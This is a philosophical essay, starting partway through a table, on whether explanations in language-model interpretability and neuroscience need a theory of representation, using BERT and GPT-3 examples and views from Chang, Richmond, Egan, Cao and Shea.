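| 1 | The response came from a single neuron or from a whole brain area | No clear difference |
| 2 | The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed somewhat more if it responded only to faces; no significant difference for neuroscientists |
| 3 | The area simply responded to faces, or also belonged to a larger network | No difference found |
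| 4 | Nothing: in every story an area that responds to faces also responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists leaned against calling this a misrepresentation |

Neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that the brain activity responded to the faces, processed them and carried information about them. Their average answer in the first study was "neither agree nor disagree" for "represents", "is about" and "identifies". Most individual answers were also near the middle, so respondents weren't split into two opposing camps. The three disciplines differed very little. Yet when asked whether cognition involves representations, an overwhelming majority in every discipline said yes.

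The third study added a fact about the area's role, that it belongs to a network, and the answers for "represents" didn't change. This counts somewhat against the idea that the stories simply left out facts the participants wanted. But they may have wanted a different kind of fact, such as that people stop recognising faces when someone disturbs the area. The fourth result is also hard to interpret. Favela and Machery suggest that scientists may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, which indicates fire but can't misrepresent it. Or the participants may reasonably have thought that a single response to a house was just noise.

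Favela and Machery worry that an unclear concept of representation leads to fruitless debates. For example, parts of the brain that control movement can become active when people think about concepts. Some neuroscientists think this activity helps represent the concepts, while others consider it incidental. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can settle this disagreement without a clearer idea of representation. But researchers could settle part of it by disturbing the activity and checking whether people had more trouble with the concepts. If they did, the activity would not be incidental, whether or not it was called representation.

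Favela and Machery don't think scientists must define their terms first. They mention research on genes and viruses, and quote the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that to "force precision by grinding out premature definitions enlightens nobody". They leave open whether scientists should clarify the concept of representation or give it up.

Much of neuroscience manages without an agreed account of representation, because "responds to" and "processes" are enough to report most results. They are not enough for the waltz example. The researcher wants to explain BERT's error by a mistake about the word "waltzes", but saying that V responded to that word doesn't imply that anything went wrong. If she used only causal words, she would have to give up that part of her explanation.

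### Measuring temperature without knowing what it was

Scientists improved their measurements of temperature before they knew what temperature was, as the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang recounts in his book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU lecture notes on the book include the astronomer Edmond Halley's complaint of 1693 that thermometers followed "Standards kept by each particular Workman, without any agreement". One remedy was to mark every thermometer at the same fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water.

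Thermometers with the same fixed points still disagreed in between. In an example from the NYU notes, a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees when one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. At most one of them can be right. To find out which, one would need to know the law that relates temperature to the expansion of the liquid:

X = f(Y),

where X is the temperature and Y is the height of the liquid. But to test this law, one would have to know X already, and the only way to find X was with a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

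Researchers face the same problem with "represents". They can measure how well a probe performs and how an intervention changes the output, but they need a rule for inferring from those measurements what a model's internal state represents. They can't check the rule against an independent list of states that represent, for example, verbs, because no such list exists.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the law by which the fluids in them expand. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, thermometers of that type must agree with one another. Regnault found that mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air at different densities. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes this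 kind of agreement as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. Agreement doesn't prove that the readings are true, and Regnault never established that air expands evenly as it gets hotter.

Chang calls such progress "epistemic iteration". In The HPS Podcast's summary, people begin from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a temperature scale based on a theory of heat engines and calculated it using Regnault's measurements. The theory came after decades of improvements to thermometers and partly depended on them.

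### What would play that part for "represents"?

Researchers could start by requiring that a method's results, such as a finding that BERT uses parts of speech, recur when someone repeats the experiment. The method in Elazar and colleagues' study of BERT did badly by this standard, because the random removal for the finer parts of speech did far more damage when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment. That was a good reason to try another method, and recognizing it didn't require an account of representation.

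Different methods should also agree with one another. If a probe, an intervention along a direction and a swap between two sentences all identified the same state of BERT as the one that marks verbs, together they would be much better evidence than any one of them alone. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws a similar lesson from Chang's book in *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*. That post, though, is about properties such as capability and alignment, which have no good measures yet.

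The comparison with temperature has limits, however. People could feel the difference between hot and cold long before they had thermometers, and they could use boiling water as a fixed point, though even this needed checking because water can get hotter than its usual boiling point before it boils. Favela and Machery's results suggest that scientists have no such clear examples of representation in the brain. For language models, researchers could build their own. They could compare a small network into which an engineer has built a variable for verbs with a network that has random parameters and can't do the task. Any method that couldn't tell these apart would be useless. But an informational account may count both networks as representing verbs, so even these fixed points aren't entirely neutral between accounts of representation.

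Methods can also agree because they share an error. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, which gave different temperatures from his. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Agreement is good evidence only if the methods could easily have disagreed. If all methods for studying BERT assume that it stores parts of speech linearly, their agreement will not be evidence for that assumption.

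A more basic difference is that a temperature is just a number, so once thermometers give the same reading, no question remains about what it stands for. Methods for studying BERT could give identical results about where V appears and what it does, and still leave open whether it means "verb" or "word that can be a verb". Temperature also turned out to be a property that a theory could describe, whereas Richmond denies that explanations by representation attribute any special property.

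The history of temperature is therefore a good reason to think that testing can begin without a theory of representation, but a weaker reason to expect testing alone to eventually settle what a state represents.

### Do models converge on a picture of reality?

Some kinds of claims about representation depend much more on a theory of representation than others. Landau and Keren accept the way engineers use the word, for instance to describe or compare activation vectors, but object when people use results about such vectors to support claims about reality.

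Their main target is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It starts from the finding that the internal states of different models become more alike as the models get larger and better. Vectors from two models are hard to compare directly because they may have different numbers of entries and arrange the same information differently. Researchers can instead compare which inputs each model treats as similar. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, let K_f(x₁, x₂) be the similarity between the vectors that model f computes for them, and let K_g(x₁, x₂) be the same for model g. The models are well aligned if K_f and K_g are similar for most pairs of inputs.

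For example, a language model might read captions about a cat, a dog and a lorry, while an image model receives the matching photographs. If each model computes similar vectors for the cat and the dog and a very different one for the lorry, the two models are aligned on these three inputs. Landau and Keren report that Huh and colleagues found more alignment between larger and more capable models, even when the models were trained on different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues explained this by proposing that all sufficiently capable models learn to approximate the same reality.

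Landau and Keren allow that the hypothesis can be read modestly, as the claim that models come to share a statistical model of whatever produces their data. But Huh and colleagues also connect it with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories progressively reveal the structure of the world. Landau and Keren argue that alignment can't support this stronger reading, because it shows that two models organise their inputs similarly but not what their states represent. Even a perfect correlation between a state and cats wouldn't establish that the state represents cats, because of the disjunction problem. One would also have to explain what fixes the content of the models' states, what those states do within each model, and how they could be wrong.

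This argument seems right. Two encyclopaedias may agree closely because both describe the world accurately, or because their editors relied on the same sources and repeated the same mistakes. People likewise choose what to write captions about and what to photograph, so models trained on captions or photographs could be similar because they learned about the world or because they learned human habits of recording it.

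Gröger and colleagues questioned the finding itself in a 2026 reanalysis called "Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: An Aristotelian View". Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models offer more opportunities for spurious correlations. Similarly, if a researcher gives each of twenty people one random number, the numbers will probably have little to do with the people's heights, but if she gives each person ten thousand, some of these will match the heights very well by chance. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported alignment effects disappeared. They took the more modest alignment that remained to mean that models converge on local structures relevant to their tasks and not on a unified picture of reality.

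Landau and Keren think this result shows that the disjunction problem may have practical consequences, but the result concerns spurious correlation, which is a different problem. A spurious correlation disappears with a better statistical test or more data, while the disjunction problem remains even when the correlations are real, as V's correlation with words that can be verbs would be. Gröger and colleagues corrected the alignment scores statistically, without needing a theory of content. If the remaining alignment is real, however, anyone who takes it as evidence about reality still has to explain why the models' states are about reality.

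### What would an account change in practice?

Williams and colleagues see a much larger role for philosophy than Landau and Keren do. They count explanations in terms of features as representational, so they would expect philosophical questions to arise in everyday research, not only when someone makes a claim about reality.

They think that distinguishing vehicle from content would already help researchers separate the question of which properties BERT represents from whether single units or directions in its vectors represent them. Philosophy also suggests new experiments. A state could stand for a single property, such as being male, or for a whole fact, such as that the doctor is male. In Harding's example, a researcher could test how GPT-3 connects M with the doctor rather than with the patient, who appears in the same sentence.

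Research on whether models can report on their own internal states gives a clearer case of philosophers changing an experiment. Early studies measured only how accurate such reports were. But a model's reports about itself could be accurate only because it had learned about similar systems. The philosopher Robert Long proposed ways to control for this, then worked with other researchers on an experiment that tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs.

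Williams and colleagues also answer the objection that researchers can do the philosophy themselves. They agree that scientists can contribute, but think that doing it well takes training and a knowledge of debates that few machine-learning researchers have. Another objection is that philosophy has no record of success in this field. They reply partly that influential papers on causal methods cite philosophers. These citations are weak evidence, because the researchers might have designed the same methods without the philosophy. The work on models' reports about themselves is better evidence, because the philosophical point led to a new comparison.

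Williams and colleagues don't expect every question to have a single answer. They compare the study of language models with biology, where people may study an animal's organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. Many researchers, by contrast, assume that only one of the sets of features that sparse autoencoders can produce is the true one. If Williams and colleagues are right, it would be a mistake to require all methods to agree the way thermometers should.

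Their examples support the claim that philosophy can improve research. But the improvements came from distinctions and partial criteria that people with different theories of representation could accept, so the examples don't support the further claim that researchers need to agree on a theory.

### Where "waltzes" and the doctor belong

A researcher can claim that BERT's vectors carry information about verbs, or that two models' vectors are aligned, without an account of representation. To claim that BERT uses the information, the researcher needs a criterion for use, but the one that Harding and Yetman roughly share is enough.

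The claim "BERT took 'waltzes' for a verb" goes further, because it attributes an error to BERT. The grammar of the sentence determines the right answer, so researchers can mostly test the claim by experiment. They need a theory of content only if they can't tell whether a state of BERT stands for "verb in this sentence" or "word that can be a verb", or if critics deny that such a state could stand for anything.

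The claim "GPT-3 represents the doctor as male" is closer to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because both are about something outside the text. The claim could mean only that GPT-3 treats the doctor the way it treats characters a text calls men. Researchers could test that reading with new prompts and interventions, and it would be enough for a developer who wanted to remove the bias. But if the claim means that a state of GPT-3 is about being male, rather than about masculine words, the researcher has to explain how training on text could give a state that content. Experiments could guide the explanation, but a theory would have to supply part of it.

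## Could "represents" explain without naming a property of the model?

Anyone who thinks that "GPT-3 represents the doctor as male" attributes a special property to a state of GPT-3 will eventually have to say what that property is. Richmond questions whether statements like this attribute one. He asks what neuroscientists gain by using the word "represents", and argues that we can answer this without knowing what representation is.

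### A different starting assumption

According to Richmond, philosophers usually reason like this:

1. Explanations that use the notion of representation are common in cognitive science and often seem to succeed, so it is important to understand how and why they work.
2. They work by attributing a special property, representation, to part of the brain.
3. To understand them, we therefore have to say what that property is.

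Cummins demands that a science that uses representation to explain things eventually say what representation is. This demand depends on the assumption that such explanations attribute a property. Richmond finds the same assumption in Shea and Ramsey. Without it, the demand no longer follows.

Richmond suggests instead that thinking of a system as representing something helps scientists because they can then use the structure of that thing as a model of the system's causes and effects. An engineer who builds a computer thinks of its electrical signals as 1s and 0s, which lets her use a logical function as a plan for the circuit. Someone who found a computer on a beach could use logic in the same way to work out what its circuits do.

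Researchers have done something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. They describe one of its parts, a pin that moves in a slot, in terms of the moon's uneven motion. When they disagree about what the pin represents, they are disagreeing about which astronomical relationship best models its movement. Richmond says his point holds whether or not the device "really" represents the moon.

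### Recognising faces

Richmond's main example is the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds selectively to faces. Suppose that the brain state B₁ occurs with an object's simple visual features (E₁), and the state B₂ with its being a face (E₂). If B₁ leads to B₂, then the relation between E₁ and E₂ is a rough model of what happens in the brain. To say that B₂ represents a face is to say which part of the model B₂ corresponds to. Scientists are here using the environment to model the brain, which is the reverse of the common claim that the brain models its environment.

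They can also use the environment to model the steps between input and output. In a simplified explanation of face recognition, the brain works out edges from what the eye receives, then shapes, then objects and their spatial relations, and finally whether something is a face. Richmond calls an explanation thoroughly representational if it describes the intermediate steps in this way. An explanation of Watt's governor is representational only in a very weak sense, because engineers mention the environment, if at all, only to describe the governor's input and output.

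Some neuroscientists think the fusiform face area represents a wider category than faces. Richmond takes the dispute to be about which tasks a model of the area has to explain. If the area helps only with tasks involving faces, and uses operations specific to faces, a model based on facts about faces will probably be good enough. Otherwise the model will also need facts about other things.

He gives a similar account of a dispute about the motor cortex, which controls movement. Some neuroscientists model its neurons as tuned to features of the body and its surroundings. Others model its activity as a pattern that develops over time and generates commands to the muscles. They argue about which model is better without arguing about what a representation is. This supports Richmond's claim that much of neuroscience can do without a definition of representation, though it leaves open whether explanations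 of errors can.

### Mistakes as departures from the model

The fusiform face area sometimes responds to things that aren't faces, so the relation between features and faces is an imperfect model of that area. Richmond replies that a useful model ignores some failures. People misjudge faces when they are tired, bored or have drunk a lot of coffee, and a model that included every such case would be more accurate but too complicated to be useful. Calling a case a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern scientists want to explain, so they can often leave it out, just as mineralogists dismiss a crystal as imperfect when it doesn't fit their prototype.

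A good model of face recognition may include its errors. People regularly see faces in things such as electrical outlets, and this pattern of error reveals something about how face recognition works.

Richmond also considers a fake face that nobody can tell from a real one. On the usual approach, one has to decide whether the area represents faces or face-like objects before saying whether it made a mistake. Richmond would ask what the response reveals about the causes of face recognition, and would call it correct or incorrect, whichever suits the model.

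### Ignoring a property without denying it

Nominalists try to understand a general word such as "red" without supposing that it names a property. Richmond calls his view "methodological nominalism" because he adopts this approach only to understand how scientific explanations work. In an earlier draft, he stresses that he isn't denying that a property of representation exists, or even that the word refers to one.

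Richmond also considers himself a realist. He holds that neurons and their activities exist, and that explanations that use "represents" can make true claims about causes in the brain. He compares these explanations to an ecologist's claim that fish became scarcer because trees disappeared. The claim can be true even though biologists tend to agree that trees have no defining property. Some philosophers argue that representations must be real because scientists have observed and manipulated them. Richmond replies that stubbing a toe on a tree gives someone good evidence that the tree exists, but not that ecology needs a definition of "tree".

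The comparison works well for claims about causes but less well for claims about error, because a tree can't be wrong about anything. Richmond's view of Harding's examples therefore depends heavily on his account of misrepresentation.

### Applying the view to "waltzes" and the doctor

Richmond doesn't discuss BERT or GPT-3, so applying his view to them is an extrapolation, but it seems a reasonable one. He expects representational explanation to be most useful for a complex system whose abilities concern something outside it, and most likely to be accurate if evolution or design has fitted the system to its surroundings. BERT is complex, and its fine-tuning fitted it to English grammar.

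In the imagined findings, the pattern V appears when a word serves as a verb, and BERT's later layers reject a sentence if V comes straight after a tensed verb. Grammar has a matching structure, in which a second tensed verb in a clause of this kind makes the sentence ungrammatical. A researcher who says that V represents "verb" can use this part of grammar as a model of BERT. For John's sentence, the model fits the later layers, which responded to V as grammar requires for a second tensed verb. It fails only at the step from "waltzes" to V. On Richmond's view, "BERT took 'waltzes' for a verb" identifies that step as the one where BERT departed from grammar.

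If V represents "word that can be a verb" instead, the model fits the step from "waltzes" to V and fails in the later layers. With the invented numbers used earlier, there are ten exceptions at the step from word to V if V represents "verb" (five missed verbs and five nouns), and five if it represents the wider category. But the wider category adds an exception in the later layers whenever such a noun follows a tensed verb. Both models describe the same causes, and a developer could prevent the error by changing either step. Richmond would presumably let the researcher choose whichever model is simpler and more useful overall.

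In the doctor example, saying that M represents "male" amounts to using facts about men as a model of GPT-3. Writers call men "he", and men can be fathers but not mothers, so M should lead GPT-3 to make matching predictions. Saying that M represents "described in masculine words" gives a different model, and a text about Viola in disguise could help to decide which is more accurate. If no text or intervention could distinguish the two, Richmond would think an explanation of GPT-3 had no further question to answer. He also thinks such an explanation can succeed without design or evolution, so the same one would apply to GPT-3 and its random twin.

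The harder problem is that Harding's researcher wants to explain an error, whereas Richmond's model may leave errors out. If BERT's error was a one-off, calling it a misrepresentation only lets the researcher ignore it. If BERT makes the same mistake with "walks" and "marches", the errors form a pattern, like seeing faces in electrical outlets, and the model should include them. But then V's appearance for these nouns and its effect on the later layers explain the rejections, and "misrepresents" adds only that grammar required something else.

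### How an explanation works, and whether it is true

Richmond asks how explanations that use "represents" work, while Harding asks how anyone can tell whether one is true. His answer bears on her question because, on his view, such an explanation succeeds only if its causal model is accurate. If changing V never altered BERT's judgements, "BERT rejected the sentence because it took 'waltzes' for a verb" would be false, whatever representation is. Harding's interventions could reveal this, so she and Richmond could use the same experiment.

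Without restrictions, however, an accurate model is too easy to find. Richmond himself says that structures from a huge variety of domains can model any system. He adds that if every good match were representation, everyone's hippocampus, the brain region that contains place cells, would represent everyone else's. He takes this to show that he hasn't offered a theory of what representation is. But the ease of finding a match is also a problem for his condition of success, since Sutter and colleagues could match an algorithm even to networks with random parameters.

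Richmond could reply that such a match doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do with new sentences. That is a good reason to reject the match, but researchers would then have to decide how simple and how predictive a model must be. A working criterion for good models may be no easier to agree on than a criterion for representation.

### Egan's gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan keeps the notion of content but places it outside the scientific theory. Her "theory proper" describes the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, its algorithm and internal structures, and the things in the environment that normally go with its internal states. She thinks this is enough to explain why the system succeeds and why it occasionally fails. Content belongs to an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the theory with the ability it explains,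 such as seeing where things are.

Egan holds that vehicles are real and have their effects however anyone interprets them, but that their content depends partly on what the scientist wants to explain. Someone explaining a frog's place in its environment will probably say that a certain state of the frog represents a fly. Someone explaining how the frog's vision works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Once a scientist has chosen "fly", the frog misrepresents what is there if it enters that state when no fly is present.

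Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content and describes Egan's gloss as "a way of marketing one's research", with only pragmatic principles behind it. That seems unfair, because Egan requires evidence for a gloss. In her example, a scientist may interpret a system's states as stock prices only if the states track the market. The scientist must also explain how the system uses them. Egan could therefore reject "BERT took 'waltzes' for a verb" if V didn't track verbs or the later layers ignored it. But if two researchers agreed on the causes and disagreed only about whether to say "verb" or "word that can be a verb", neither would be wrong about BERT, though one description might suit a given purpose better.

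Egan holds that a theory posits representations only if it identifies internal states and the causal processes they take part in. In the doctor example, a researcher who has seen only GPT-3's two answers has identified neither. Egan would presumably treat "GPT-3 represents the doctor as male" as a placeholder that can guide the search for a mechanism. That reading fits common practice, since such explanations usually begin as guesses based on a model's mistakes.

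But it may be difficult to keep content out of the theory. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies object that attributing content is central to how scientists identify the causal structures that Egan considers real. For example, a researcher would find V by training a probe on words that people had labelled as nouns and verbs. Without the labels, she would have little reason to single out V from many other patterns.

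Egan accepts that content can guide a search, but denies that content is therefore part of what the search discovers. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, she adds that scientists want a theory to hold even where a particular gloss doesn't apply. If BERT received a string of numbers, for instance, talk of verbs would be pointless, but a causal description of V's effects could still be true. This answers the objection about V's effects, but the researcher still relies on grammar when she decides which pattern to study.

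### Useful fictions

A fictionalist about representation treats talk of representations as a useful pretence. A reader can correctly say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, although no such man existed. Similarly, a fictionalist could say that "BERT took 'waltzes' for a verb" is correct within the pretence but not literally true. A bad explanation would be wrong even within the pretence, just as it is wrong to say that Holmes lives in Oxford Street.

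Mark Sprevak's *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013) presents fictionalism as attractive because it would let scientists keep talking about representations without anyone having to explain them in natural terms. Sprevak then argues that fictionalism doesn't avoid the need for such an explanation, and that fictional representations can't provide the explanations that cognitive science requires.

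The objection about explaining is serious, because a fictional state can't cause BERT to reject a sentence. Egan rejects fictionalism for this reason. A fictionalist could reply that V is real and only its content is fictional, but that view would be very close to Egan's. Fictionalists still appeal to a property of representation, though only in a pretence, while Richmond thinks the property is irrelevant.

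### Cao's pragmatism

Harding says in a footnote that her approach could count as a kind of "representational pragmatism", a view she credits to the philosopher Rosa Cao. For Cao, something is a representation because researchers can identify it repeatedly and manipulate it to get the effects they expect of a representation. If researchers could find V in new sentences and change BERT's judgements by altering it, V could count as a representation of verbs. If they kept failing, the claim that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb would lose its support, and on Cao's view V would not be a representation that they had simply failed to detect.

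In practice this is close to Harding's approach. But Harding treats a successful intervention as evidence about the model, while Cao treats success as part of what makes something a representation.

Cao doesn't think every use of the word explains something. In slides for a 2022 workshop, *What are representations for?*, she distinguishes four notions of representation: people's thoughts and experiences, patterns of brain activity that vary with something of interest, anything that plays the role of standing for something, and schemes that match contents with physical arrangements. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), she said that researchers may keep using the word for things that have little to do with mental representations. She objects to switching between the senses and "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't". Machery replied that neuroscientists do keep the senses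 apart. Cao's warning applies to anyone who finds that V varies with verbs and then, without checking what V does, explains BERT's error by what V represents.

### Acting on a vector because of what it represents

Developers who want to remove a gender bias choose which vector to change based on what they think it represents. In the experiment on OLMo, an activation from the word "prostate" changed the pronouns in sentences about nurses. Someone who thought this activation represented "male" would have expected the change, but someone who knew only that it came from "prostate" would not. This suggests that ideas about what a vector represents guide such work and are not just added afterwards.

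Richmond can accept this, since on his view facts about men served as a model of OLMo and correctly predicted a new effect. A realist might ask why the prediction succeeded if the activation doesn't really represent being male. Richmond would answer that the success supports what that model implies about causes inside OLMo, and that positing a further property of representing wouldn't improve the prediction.

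He seems right in this case, because the researchers only needed to know where to intervene and what would change. But a developer who calls the result a bias also thinks the model's answers were wrong in some way, and causes alone don't determine whether they were.

### Shea's reply

For Shea, correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. In *Content is pragmatic*, a review of Shea's book, Egan (2020) objects that both can be explained by correlations between internal states and the environment, without mentioning content. She also argues that Shea's theory picks out a single content only by relying on scientists' preference for simple explanations. The frog's state correlates with flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects, and these correlations are equally objective.

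Shea answers in *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies* that causes determine content, whatever anyone wants to explain. He describes a rat that sets off from a place L in a maze and finds food. A place cell fires as the rat leaves. L also has a black dot on the floor and a particular view, so the cell's firing correlates with the place, the dot and the view. But the rat found food because it started from L, and finding food reinforced its behaviour, so the cell represents the place. Similarly, being black doesn't help a fly nourish a frog, and an object's volume doesn't tip a scale, even though bigger objects are usually heavier.

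On this view, V represents "verb" because of what BERT's fine-tuning rewarded, even if a researcher would find the wider category more convenient.

Shea replies that correlations can explain how a system reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success rather than a failure. A complete list of the causes of GPT-3's answers wouldn't show whether any answer was a mistake. For Shea, the standard for success comes from whatever process stabilised the behaviour, such as learning.

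Egan finds it in the ability the scientist set out to explain. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she writes that a gloss lets scientists sort the runs of a causal process into accurate ones and mistakes. A reader objected that scientists already describe the ability in terms of content before they have a theory, as when they say an animal "knows" where something is. Egan agreed but replied that their explanation of the ability needn't use such terms.

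For "waltzes", Shea and Egan can use the same standard, because BERT's labels came from the grammatical judgements that researchers wanted it to reproduce. Their standards differ in the doctor example. By Shea's standard, the original GPT-3's bias was not a failure if it helped to predict text. A developer may still want to remove the bias because it is unfair to users. The developer's standard comes from what she wants the model to do, which fits Egan's view better.

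But on Egan's view, whether GPT-3 misrepresented the doctor depends on what the person asking wants to explain. Anyone who thinks the question has a single answer will need a theory like Shea's.

### Is a deflationary view an account of representation?

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes Egan's deflationism as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. According to Ramsey's *Defending Representation Realism* (2021), deflationists deny that representational theories owe their value to objectively real states that play a representational role in the brain. Critics doubt that deflationism is a stable alternative. Richmond reports their argument that if being a representation is trivial, deflationism is hard to tell apart from the view that there are no representations, and if it isn't, deflationism is an ordinary theory of representation with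 unusual conditions.

Egan says she offers no general metaphysical theory of representation, but she says when a scientific theory posits representations. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, quotes her as saying that a causal theory with a suitable gloss gives us "full-blooded representation". Her view is a philosophical account of representation in cognitive science, even if it isn't an account of a natural relation between states and things. Cao's view is more clearly a philosophical account of representation because, as Richmond points out, she states conditions that brain activity must meet to count as a representation.

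Richmond avoids the dilemma by giving no such conditions. His philosophical account is of a kind of explanation. Hochstein, in *When Naturalisms Collide*, cites Richmond among those who use successful science to judge which notions are acceptable. He doubts that anyone can keep this project separate from the metaphysical one, and argues that each constantly draws on the other.

If Hochstein is right, Richmond can't avoid metaphysics altogether. Calling a model of BERT accurate, for instance, requires some view of what BERT's parts are and what it is for one part to affect another. But that isn't a view about representation, so Hochstein would have to show that Richmond needs one of those too.

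Someone can also reject all these deflationary views and still agree with Richmond that scientists don't have to wait for a theory of representation. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* doubts fictionalism and pragmatism, and compares trying to explain representation in natural terms to trying to understand genes and species. Yet it holds that scientists may legitimately appeal to representation whether or not that explanation succeeds. A researcher could therefore believe that V really has the property of representing verbs, and test whether it caused BERT's error, before anyone has said what that property is.
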